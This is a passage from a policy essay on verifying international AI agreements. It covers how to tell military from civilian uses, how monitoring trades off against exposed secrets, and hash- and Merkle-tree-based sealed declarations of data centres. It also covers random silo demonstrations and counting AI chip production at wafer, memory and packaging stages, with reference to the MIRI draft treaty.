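
### Telling uses apart, and what else inspectors would see

The trade-off is mild for some technologies and severe for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed, and how fast a civilian version could be converted to military use. If the two uses look alike, the verifier needs closer access. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more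 widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets inspectors are likely to come across.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies on both properties. Some technologies changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreement possible if inspections are limited |
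| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including biotechnology since 1953, drones and cyber weapons. A "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Missiles in silos belong in the top left, but missiles did not start there. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known pads, so American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the new differences between missiles and space rockets. The two explanations are compatible, since a satellite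 can distinguish two kinds of rocket only if they look or behave differently.

Biotechnology is in the bottom right. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, often in a building full of commercial secrets. He adds that the talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention also failed for ordinary political reasons, including disputes over export controls.

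Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone as well. They reason that any sign of a system's purpose would be buried in its code, and that states will not show each other code that could reveal so much about their other weapons and products. They call the challenges of telling military uses from civilian ones "insurmountable". However, their study leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it did not test limits on AI chips or computing. An agreement on computing could also ignore the difference between military and civilian uses. If both states must declare every training run above a threshold, the verifier needs to know only whether a run was above it and whether the state declared it, not whether the run was for a chatbot or a weapon.

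Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s. The great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military, so that nobody would have had to distinguish tractors from tanks. The ban would have done enormous harm to civilian life. Requiring civilian developers to declare large training runs burdens them far less, so it is a more realistic way to avoid the same problem.

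A broad rule makes violations easier to recognise but does not reduce integration. Large AI data centres are easier to find than a fermenter, so Daley places them between missile silos and biotechnology. Yet the same cluster can serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking how heavily the chips were used last month may also learn which facilities support national security.

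Owners could reduce this overlap by building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends. Close monitoring would then expose less. The history of the missile silos suggests that such design choices matter, although neither superpower moved its missiles into silos to help inspectors. But separation would deprive military users of the flexibility of sharing a large commercial cluster, and would make their data centres easier for an enemy to identify and attack.

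### Three inspections or seven

The illustration above assumed a required detection chance of 0.75. In real negotiations, the parties argue about what chance to require. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the doubtful sites. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

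Suppose, for illustration, that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and that five of them were secret tests. Three inspections of randomly chosen tremors would have about a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have about a 55 per cent chance. Inspectors with good intelligence would do better. But no seismologist could say whether a 28 per cent chance was enough to deter Moscow, or whether raising it to 55 per cent was worth four more visits by foreigners who might be spies.

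Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how politicians used technical doubts. One of these concerned cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large underground chamber. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the chamber, and the other traces the work would leave. Both sides of the debate over the test ban relied on real physics. Opponents assumed that everything would go well for the cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard the scheme would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

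Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. In their view, hawks can block an agreement only because the trade-off is usually severe. If intrusive inspections carried little risk, a government could use them to satisfy its hawks. This is probably too optimistic about opponents who dislike the agreement for other reasons, since they can keep raising the standard. In the illustration, raising the required chance of detection from 0.75 to 0.9 rules out level 3, even though neither the technology nor the inspected party's conduct has changed. That leaves only level 4, whose harm of 20 outweighs the benefit of even the agreement worth 10.

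The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide what size of undeclared training run the verifier must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. They would also need a rule for adding up the parts of a run spread over several sites. Daley expects some challenges on these points to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements. He proposes that independent teams test evasion methods under assumptions the parties agree on beforehand, then publish their conclusions with uncertainty ranges but keep the methods secret. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its work took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

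### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder, because the analysis that finds a hidden training run also finds secrets in harmless data. A series of reports on total chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. Even a narrow report could help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready if it is combined with satellite images and data on power consumption, hiring and publications. A rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the inspected party has to consider what both present and future systems might extract.

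The inspected party fears what its rival may infer from its data, so it shares less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians and officials who must approve the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of verification. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive access, which increases the fear of spying.

A stronger monitor could destroy a deal. In the earlier example, the agreement is worth 5 and the filter lowers the exposure cost of level 3 to 4. Suppose new analysis raises detection at level 3 from 0.80 to 0.85 but also raises the exposure cost from 4 to 6. At level 2, it raises detection from 0.60 to 0.70. Level 3's exposure cost now exceeds the value of the agreement, and detection at level 2 is still below the required 0.75, so neither level is acceptable to both parties. If the same advance had raised detection at level 2 to 0.76 at an exposure cost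 below 5, the parties could have agreed on less access than before. Daley claims that improvement can shrink the room for agreement, and whether it does depends on whether detection or exposure grows faster.

Daley offers a mechanism but no measurements. Satellites helped to make SALT I possible, but this doesn't contradict Daley's argument, because satellites collect pictures whether or not an agreement exists. A state that rejects a treaty is still exposed to them, so signing adds little to what they reveal. Chip records are different because the inspected party can withhold them by staying out of the agreement. Daley's argument is therefore strongest for the later stages of verification, which depend most on data that the inspected party supplies.

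### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley answers the feedback problem with a requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring should show the verifier whether a party complied, while keeping that fact technically and institutionally separate from all other information. The inspected party should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to state what each method can reveal and test how much leaks when a verifier asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. The INF sensor met part of this requirement at one factory gate. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to reveal secrets. Daley regards it as conjecture that monitoring frontier computing could achieve this against a hostile state.

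The evidence so far comes from small, non-adversarial settings. Daley cites unnamed recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he gives no figures from it. He says the work does not establish that leakage can be filtered across a whole regime facing a state adversary.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) addresses a related problem, checking claims about private computer code. An AI system inside protected hardware examines the code and answers the verifier's questions, and the verifier receives a signed result without seeing the code. A fixed budget of questions limits what a dishonest verifier could extract to about 80 bits per session, roughly ten letters of text, which is tiny compared with a large body of code. In tests with deliberately incorrect examples, the system distinguished compliant from non-compliant code.

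A limit in bits restricts how much information a verifier learns, but not how valuable that information is. A single bit can reveal whether a state trained a model for its navy. Leakage can add up, since 1,000 sessions at the maximum would yield 80,000 bits, or about 10 kilobytes. In one of the system's two modes, an outside AI company also sees some of the private data. A Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to accept this arrangement if the company were American.

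Companies have begun to try such filters on real models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. With partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, it arranged to test a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks in a protected computing environment that would keep the testers' questions secret from the company. The partners all wanted the test to work, and evaluating a single model is a much smaller task than monitoring all of a rival's computing hardware.

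Neither rival will trust a filter that the other built. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design meant to work without chips that both sides trust. Evidence from the AI servers goes into an isolated environment that releases only limited information, and repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring guard against tampering.

An international body could act as a human filter by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but in practice both states must believe that the body will report violations and that the rival's spies have not penetrated it. The experience of the inspectors in Iraq is not reassuring. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead requires its technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives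 or generates, so that each can reach its own verdict. This makes it hard for the body to hide a violation, but it also gives all the collateral information to the two states most likely to exploit it. Filtering that information would reduce each state's ability to judge compliance for itself.

### Limits on access, and where they stop working

Simpler methods can protect secrets. Under managed access, the host lets inspectors in but controls what they see, for example by covering equipment, switching off screens or choosing their route. If the host blocks something the inspectors need, it has to offer other evidence. The soft covers on warheads under New START followed the same principle. In a data centre, an operator could let inspectors count chips while hiding customers' names and the work on the machines.

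Negotiators have also limited where and when inspections happen. Vaynman and Volpe describe how inspectors under the Korean armistice counted weapons only at designated ports of entry, and how those under the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt worked only in certain zones. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited both the places and the times of inspections. The INF treaty ended inspections after a set period, which reduced the time available for spying. An AI agreement could admit inspectors only to halls with more than a certain number of chips, or only on set dates, although set dates would give a cheater time to prepare.

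Baker concludes from the nuclear record that these concerns need not prevent verification. Baker argues that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would shrink to a level that states managed successfully in nuclear arms control. One preparation is to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware while protecting private information. This is a fair reply to the claim that secrecy makes verification impossible, because inspectors worked in many nuclear plants and missile bases, which hold some of a state's most sensitive secrets.

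The nuclear comparison is weaker when AI computing is integrated with military or intelligence work. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states tolerated nuclear inspections partly because nuclear technology is separate from other activities. Even an inspector with full access to a civilian reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials feared that inspections would lead to industrial espionage in the nuclear industry, but they did not mention wider military risks. A data centre that trains only commercial models resembles a civilian reactor fairly well. But in a cluster shared with intelligence agencies or the armed forces, even careful inspectors may learn about operations unrelated to the agreement.

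The parties could leave such clusters out. Similarly, the Iran deal closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that omission because access could have given the United States targets for a future attack, and because imperfect monitoring may still be enough. For AI, that depends on how many chips the parties leave out. At the speeds assumed earlier, 2,000 uninspected chips would need about four years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap on the uninspected clusters would therefore limit the danger without opening them to inspectors. But each state would have to reveal roughly how much computing its military uses, and the other would need some way to check that number from outside.

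## Declaring everything at the start and revealing it in steps

American plans for disarming North Korea called for it to start by declaring its whole nuclear programme. According to *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019), the declaration would have covered the location, type and status of every weapon, the sites where North Korea made, tested and stored weapons, and its quantities of nuclear material. The request was reasonable from the American side, because inspectors cannot check a declaration they don't have. But North Korea would have been giving a hostile power a list of targets before getting anything in return, and the United States would have kept the list if the talks collapsed.

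A state that declares its sites a few at a time can wait to see which ones its rival has already found and declare only those.

Philippe and colleagues propose that the state write its complete declaration at the start but hand over only a short code, which would reveal any later change to the text. The state keeps the declaration and reveals it one site at a time, and the verifier checks each part against the code. The state therefore has to decide whether to lie before it knows which sites the verifier will ask about. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had suggested in 2005 that cryptography could help with this problem, and Glaser and Philippe (2017) had explored a version for warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. They noted that early records would also let a state prove the history of a particular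 warhead years later.

A list of data centres is less sensitive than a list of hidden warheads, since the largest data centres are hard to conceal. It could still serve as a target list. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty against superintelligence, notes that gathering chips in declared facilities would make them easier to destroy if a party persisted in violating the treaty. Outsiders could also locate the buildings more easily than they could learn how many chips each one holds or which ones are used for military work.

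### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash, but a small change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

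With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work out an unpredictable text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash. A state can therefore publish the hash of a secret statement without revealing the statement, and cannot later produce a different one that matches the hash.

The secrecy fails if the statement is easy to guess. Suppose a state publishes the hash of "Site 6: 30,000 chips". A rival could hash the same sentence with every number from 0 to 200,000 and look for a match, which would take a computer less than a second. To prevent this, the state adds a long random number before hashing:

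commitment = Hash(random number, statement)

If the random number has 256 bits, the rival would have to search about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, which no computer can do. The state opens the commitment by revealing the statement and the random number, and the verifier computes the hash itself.

### One code for a whole country

With a single commitment to the whole declaration, the state could only reveal everything at once. Philippe and colleagues instead use a Merkle tree, a structure named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Each site has its own commitment at the bottom of the tree, called a leaf. The leaves join in pairs, and each pair has a parent, which is the hash of the two together:

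parent = Hash(left child, right child)

The parents then join in pairs in the same way, until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any leaf changes every hash above it, so the root commits the state to every leaf. The state has to hand over only the root at the start, which North Korean diplomats could bring to the first meeting on a piece of paper.

If the tree contained only a list of sites, North Korea could prove that a site was on the list, but could not easily prove that one was missing without revealing the others. The tree therefore covers the whole map. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over a rectangle that contains North Korea, 7 degrees of longitude wide and 6 degrees of latitude high. The grid lines are one minute apart, or a sixtieth of a degree, which is the precision that existing arms control agreements use for coordinates. Neighbouring points are about 1.15 miles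 apart from north to south and 0.89 miles apart from east to west. The number of points is:

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200

Each point has its own leaf. The point's column and row numbers, each written as nine binary digits, form an 18-bit path from the root to that leaf. Each digit gives the branch to take. For example, the point in column 420 and row 360 has the path 110100100101101000.

Philippe and colleagues expected North Korea to have only about 100 to 200 sites to declare. Each of the remaining 151,000 or so leaves holds a commitment to the statement that no site is at that point. North Korea could open one of these to prove that it had declared nothing there. Every empty leaf also needs its own random number. Otherwise all empty leaves would have the same hash, and a verifier who received a neighbouring leaf's hash during an opening could tell whether that neighbour was empty.

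The method would also work for a much larger country. A rectangle around China, about 62 degrees wide and 36 degrees high, would contain some 8 million points at the same precision, each with a 24-bit path. To prove that one entry belonged to the tree, China would have to send 24 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data.

A state can also open a single entry in steps. In the design for a weapons storage site, an outer message gives the type of facility, its coordinates, its status and the hash of an inner message. The inner message lists the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer message to reveal the location and keep the inventory secret until shortly before an inspection. It could not change the declared inventory in the meantime, because the outer message contains the inner one's hash. The inner message would need its own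 random number, or the verifier could guess the inventory once it knew the location.

The outer message also includes a random number that the inspectors supply. This proves that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving the number.

### A hypothetical example with eight data centres

Suppose a state has 400,000 AI chips in eight data centres. To keep the example small, the tree has one leaf for each data centre instead of one for each point on a map. The state commits to the location and chip count of every site and gives the verifier the root. It also announces the total of 400,000, which the verifier can immediately compare with factory and shipping records.

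Six months later, the state opens the entry for Site 6, which lists 30,000 chips. To connect that entry to the root, the verifier also needs three sibling hashes, one for each level of the tree: the hash of Site 5, the combined hash of Sites 7 and 8, and the combined hash of Sites 1 to 4.

| What the state supplies | What the verifier computes |
|---|---|
| The entry for Site 6 and its random number | Hash of Site 6 |
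| Hash of Site 5 | Hash of Sites 5–6 = Hash(Site 5, Site 6) |
| Hash of Sites 7–8 | Hash of Sites 5–8 = Hash(Sites 5–6, Sites 7–8) |
| Hash of Sites 1–4 | Root = Hash(Sites 1–4, Sites 5–8) |

If the result matches the root from six months earlier, the original declaration listed Site 6 with exactly that location and chip count, because the root would be different if the state had since changed even one digit.

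The three sibling hashes do not reveal where the other seven sites are or how many chips each one has. The verifier can calculate by subtraction that those sites should hold 370,000 chips between them if the announced total is right. It cannot confirm this yet, because the tree fixes each entry but does not prove what the entries add up to. It also cannot tell whether all seven leaves describe real data centres, because some could be dummies that the state included to hide how many sites it has.

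### Challenging a suspected site

Opening the entry for Site 6 tests whether that entry is correct. To test whether the declaration is complete, the verifier needs the version of the tree that covers the whole map. Suppose the state used that version, and satellite images later show a building with heavy cooling equipment and new power lines in a remote province. The verifier sends the building's coordinates, which correspond to one leaf, and the state opens that leaf.

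If the leaf contains a data centre, the state declared the building at the start. It can open just the outer message to confirm the location and leave the chip count for a later inspection. If the leaf is empty, inspectors would have to visit the building to check that it contains nothing the agreement covers. If they find AI chips there, the state cannot claim that it had declared the site but not yet revealed it, an excuse always available to a state that declares its sites a few at a time.

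Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure gives the state good reason to declare everything at the outset. That reason is stronger when the verifier has better intelligence, because the tree cannot be used to find an undeclared site and somebody has to notice the building first. A state confident of hiding a small data centre has little reason to declare it.

When a verifier challenges a location, it also reveals what its satellites or informants have noticed. If challenges were unlimited, it could name one location after another until it had the full list of targets. The 2019 scheme doesn't limit the number of challenges, but an agreement would probably need to, and the parties could argue over the limit as Moscow and Washington argued over test-ban inspections in 1963.

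### False entries, refusals and old data

A commitment keeps a state from changing its declaration undetected, but it doesn't show that the declaration was true. If Site 6 has 50,000 chips and the sealed entry lists 30,000, the hashes will still match when the state opens the entry, and only inspectors who count the chips can discover the difference.

Who chooses the next site therefore matters. If one of the eight entries is false, a verifier that picks four sites at random has a 50 per cent chance of reaching it, but a state that decides the order can leave that site until last. Philippe and colleagues accept that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but think North Korea may prefer to begin with sites that are less sensitive or already known.

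Only the state can open its declaration in this scheme, although the word "escrow" may suggest that a third party holds it and releases it once certain conditions are met. The appendix on secure declarations in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, edited by Göttsche and Glaser, compares the scheme to a safe that the state guards jointly with others but that nobody can force open. If the state walks out of the talks or destroys its random numbers, the verifier is left with a root from which it can learn nothing. A refusal to open an entry would be a warning sign. The state might be hiding a false entry, but it might also think that the other side has not kept its commitments.

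Entries also go out of date. The North Korean plan avoids much of this problem by assuming a freeze, in which the state stops making weapons material and agrees not to move weapons between sites. But AI companies constantly buy new chips and replace old ones, so a sealed list of data centres could be wrong within weeks. The state could issue a new, digitally signed root at regular intervals and include the hash of the previous one, which would create a chain of declarations that it could not rewrite without being detected.

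The appendix to Göttsche and Glaser's report describes how this might work for a limit on warheads. The parties would exchange new declarations regularly, for example every 48 hours, with a hashed entry for each warhead. An inspector would pick an entry at random without knowing which site it belonged to. The host would then reveal the site and every other entry for it, and stop all movement there until inspectors had compared the entries with the warheads. The number of entries would be public, but a state could hide the exact size of its arsenal by adding dummy entries.

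If a state used one entry for each chip, this method would send inspectors to large data centres more often. In the example, Site 6 has 30,000 of the 400,000 chips, so it would come up 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if each of the eight sites were equally likely to be chosen. Operators might still claim that the chips an inspector wants to see have left since the last declaration. To limit such claims, Baker suggests requiring data centres and storage facilities to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on.

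Hash functions can become less secure over time. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. An inspected party could exploit this kind of weakness by preparing two declarations with the same root and deciding later which one to reveal. With a secure 256-bit function, finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. Rival states may also distrust each other's choice of function. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side propose one and that the parties combine them so that the result remains secure as long as either function is. If doubts arose later, the state could issue new commitments with stronger functions.

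### Proving that silos are empty without a treaty

Hashes could also help a state that has no treaty partner. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report by Patton and Podvig for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes "demonstrative verification". A state makes a public promise, publishes a procedure for checking it, and carries out the procedure in a way that outsiders can follow with tools such as commercial satellites.

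In the main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. It publishes a list of all 300 silos and, separately, 200 hashes, one for each silo it says is empty. Nobody else can tell which hash belongs to which silo. Every six months, a public source of random numbers selects one of the hashes, and the state opens the matching silo to show that it is empty. One possible source is a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport.

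The state could show that the silo is empty by leaving its cover open long enough for satellites to photograph it. Missiles and warheads need a controlled environment, so a state would be very unlikely to expose them to the weather. The state could also livestream the opening and place a distinctive marker beside the silo. Satellites could photograph the marker days later to confirm the location.

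Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles in its silos, so that 50 of the 200 silos on its list are loaded. Each demonstration has a one in four chance of selecting a loaded silo, and the chance that at least one of four demonstrations does so is 68 per cent. The state could remove the extra missiles before each demonstration and put them back afterwards, but Patton and Podvig estimate that this would take 100 loading and unloading operations every six months and would probably attract attention. They propose selecting the silo only a day in advance, to leave no time to empty it. That seems to leave little margin, because they also say that removing the warheads could take as little as several hours, and removing the missile several more.

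The state could cheat more effectively by listing the 150 silos that really are empty and entering 50 of them twice, so that every silo it had to open would be empty. To guard against this, the procedure reveals two entries each time and then picks one of the two silos for the demonstration. But the chance that both entries name the same silo is 50 in 19,900, or about one in 400, which Patton and Podvig acknowledge is small. Outsiders could not reliably find duplicates by comparing several demonstrations either, because the state can issue a new list whenever it moves missiles.

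A Merkle tree with one leaf for each of the 300 silos would prevent duplicates, because each silo would appear only once. But a random draw from all 300 would sometimes select a loaded silo, and the state would have to reveal where one of its missiles was.

Much of this would not carry over to data centres. A satellite cannot count servers through a roof, and a verifier would usually want to confirm that the declared chips were present, not that a building was empty. The public random draw would be more useful, because a state could publish the root for its data centres and let the draw decide which one to open next, so that neither side controlled the order.

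### Sealed declarations for AI chips

No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply this kind of escrow to a state's list of chips or data centres. Under the low-tech plan in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, countries would openly report their AI data centres and keep a registry of the chips in them, and inspectors would check a random sample. In its high-tech alternative, the chips would report their own locations, possibly only roughly.

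The closest AI proposals use commitments for activity inside a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all the information entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the original data for checking. Under the design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the verifier would likewise receive signed hashes of evidence about the chips' work, while the inspected party kept the evidence itself. Both designs cover only known data centres, so they would not show whether a state had left one off its list.

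An escrow could be most useful for the military clusters that states want to keep closed to inspectors. A state could announce the total number of chips in those clusters, seal the figures for each site, and open them a few years later, when the chips were obsolete and their locations less sensitive. The delay would make the agreement easier to accept but weaken its protection. If a sealed entry concealed 50,000 extra chips, the state could finish a large undeclared training run long before anyone opened the entry.

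## The production stage: monitoring chip factories and their equipment

A state can seal a false inventory of its chips, so the verifier needs a total from another source, such as chip factories.

### Where inspectors could count

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Lithography machines and other tools build circuits on it layer by layer, and the manufacturer then cuts it into rectangular logic dies. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. A packaging plant sets the memory stacks beside the logic dies on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense wiring that connects them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two logic dies to eight memory stacks, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* calls this combination of processor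 and HBM the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips. After testing, another plant builds the chips into servers.

| Counting point | What inspectors could count | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Machines installed, and wafers passing through them | What the machines print |
| Wafers | Wafers started each month | The type and size of the dies, and how many work |
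| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks delivered to each packaging plant | AI chips that use other memory |
| Packaging | Finished packages | Dies that leave unpackaged |
| Testing | Packages that pass, with their serial numbers | Rejects that still work well enough to use |
| Server assembly | Chips in each server | Chips that someone diverted beforehand |

The early steps still depend mainly on ASML, TSMC and three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although Chinese manufacturers are now adding a fourth source. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this process was probably running at only two or three plants.

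### From wafers to chips

The standard measure of a factory's size, wafer starts per month, is a poor guide to how many chips it makes. The OECD uses it to measure capacity, meaning the largest number of wafers a factory can process in a month, regardless of the type of chip, the size of the die or the share of chips that work. The OECD also notes that the available data do not break this capacity down by process technology.

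To convert wafers into chips, an inspector first needs the number of dies that fit on a wafer. A common approximation, for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A die of 814 mm² is just below the limit of about 850 mm² that Epoch AI gives for a single logic die. At that size, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies per wafer, so a thousand wafers give about 63,000 candidate dies.

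The inspector also needs to know the yield, which is the share of dies that work. At a yield of 60 per cent, the thousand wafers give 37,800 working dies, and at 80 per cent they give 50,400. If each chip uses one die, a factory that declared 60 per cent while achieving 80 could hide 12,600 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, those chips would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 230 days.

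An inspector cannot assume that one chip design's yield applies to another. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially as die area increases. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei moved from two logic dies of about 665 mm² in one chip to two of about 400 mm² in its successor. If 20 per cent of the larger dies worked, about 38 per cent of the smaller ones would work at the same defect density.

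Manufacturers keep yields secret because they reveal costs and how well a process works. Inspectors could avoid asking for the yield by counting packaged chips as they leave the plant. But this hides the yield only if the inspectors don't also know how many wafers went in. Anyone who knows that 1,000 wafers of this design produced 37,800 chips can calculate that the yield was 60 per cent. The parties would have to choose between protecting the yield and using wafer counts as a second check.

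Rejected dies create a similar problem. At a 60 per cent yield, 25,200 dies from the thousand wafers go to scrap, and good dies could leave the plant with them. Some of the rejects are useful too. Tom's Hardware reported that four out of five chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon missed their targets, but that the company might still use some of them in weaker products. A plant could crush its rejects in front of inspectors, mixed with scrap from other products so that nobody could count them.

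Counting memory stacks provides a check on chip output that does not depend on the yield of the logic dies. If a packaging plant receives eight million stacks and puts eight in each chip, it can make at most one million chips. If it declares 900,000, it has to account for the other 800,000 stacks, which might be in storage or in packages that failed. Supplying a hidden production line would also be difficult. IFP, an American think tank, finds that the leading American AI chips compete for scarce logic wafers, HBM or packaging capacity, so a secret customer would have to take these from someone else or use an unmonitored supplier.

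### How much is China making?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing capacity is much wider, with Huawei's chips equal in capacity to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total capacity is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

Huawei is only part of the Chinese industry. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of the year, when Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 34 per cent of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000. These figures imply that the market was about two million chips and that other companies shipped roughly 740,000 of them, so inspectors who monitored only Huawei's production would miss more chips than they counted.

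Outsiders disagree about the factories as well. In February, Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, had forecast that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, an estimate it called conservative. The two figures may use different definitions of "advanced", and the first measures output while the second measures capacity. Even so, a threefold gap shows how little outsiders can establish about the leading Chinese factories without access.

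China would need an accurate count of American chips too. One per cent of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 13 days. A 4 per cent error in counting Nvidia's output would exceed Huawei's entire production. An estimate from wafers and yields cannot be that precise, so the verifier would have to count finished chips one by one.

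### The production article of the MIRI draft

Article VI of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 covers chip production. They aim to halt progress towards superintelligence, so the article's rules are stricter than those needed for an agreement to declare large training runs.

A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of every plant that makes or might make AI chips, along with key inputs. Monitoring would start when factories make the logic and memory dies and continue until the finished chips are in a declared data centre. Where monitoring is not possible, production would have to stop until it is. A plant that closes or switches to other products would stay in the system until inspectors had overseen the change.

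The article treats equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, subject to tracking, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that AI chips are useful for a few years but a factory can make them for much longer, and that a state could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. States outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment, which gives them a reason to join.

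The equipment rule would be hard for either the United States or China to accept, because it also covers sales within a country. The United States could stop a Chinese toolmaker from selling to SMIC, and China could stop an American chipmaker from buying new machines.

The Executive Council could also cap annual production at a level that lets parties replace old chips and expand modestly, but not build up a stockpile that would shorten breakout time. Suppose a party has chips with a total capacity of 10 million H100-equivalents, and each chip lasts five years. It needs 2 million H100-equivalents a year to keep that capacity constant, while 4 million a year would double it in five years. Scher and colleagues do not specify the cap's unit. If it limited the number of chips, a manufacturer could comply and still produce more total capacity by making each chip more powerful. Epoch AI estimates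 that the average Nvidia chip of 2026 has almost four times the capacity of an H100. An agreement that only required states to declare training runs would not need a cap, because its members would be free to keep expanding.

Scher and colleagues cite the gate monitoring of missile factories under the INF Treaty as a precedent. It supports the legal case for monitoring chip factories better than the practical one, because a missile filled a railcar, whereas a van can carry thousands of AI chips, and inspectors cannot easily tell what a chip does by looking at it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and leave the methods to an annex. They also note that the IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect, and builders of new chip factories could follow similar ones.

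The most important factories are in Taiwan, and neither Washington nor Beijing could simply open them to inspectors. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. However, the draft relies on China being able to verify compliance for itself, and Taiwan would find a Chinese inspector at TSMC harder to accept than an IAEA inspector at a reactor.

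### Other plans for factory inspection

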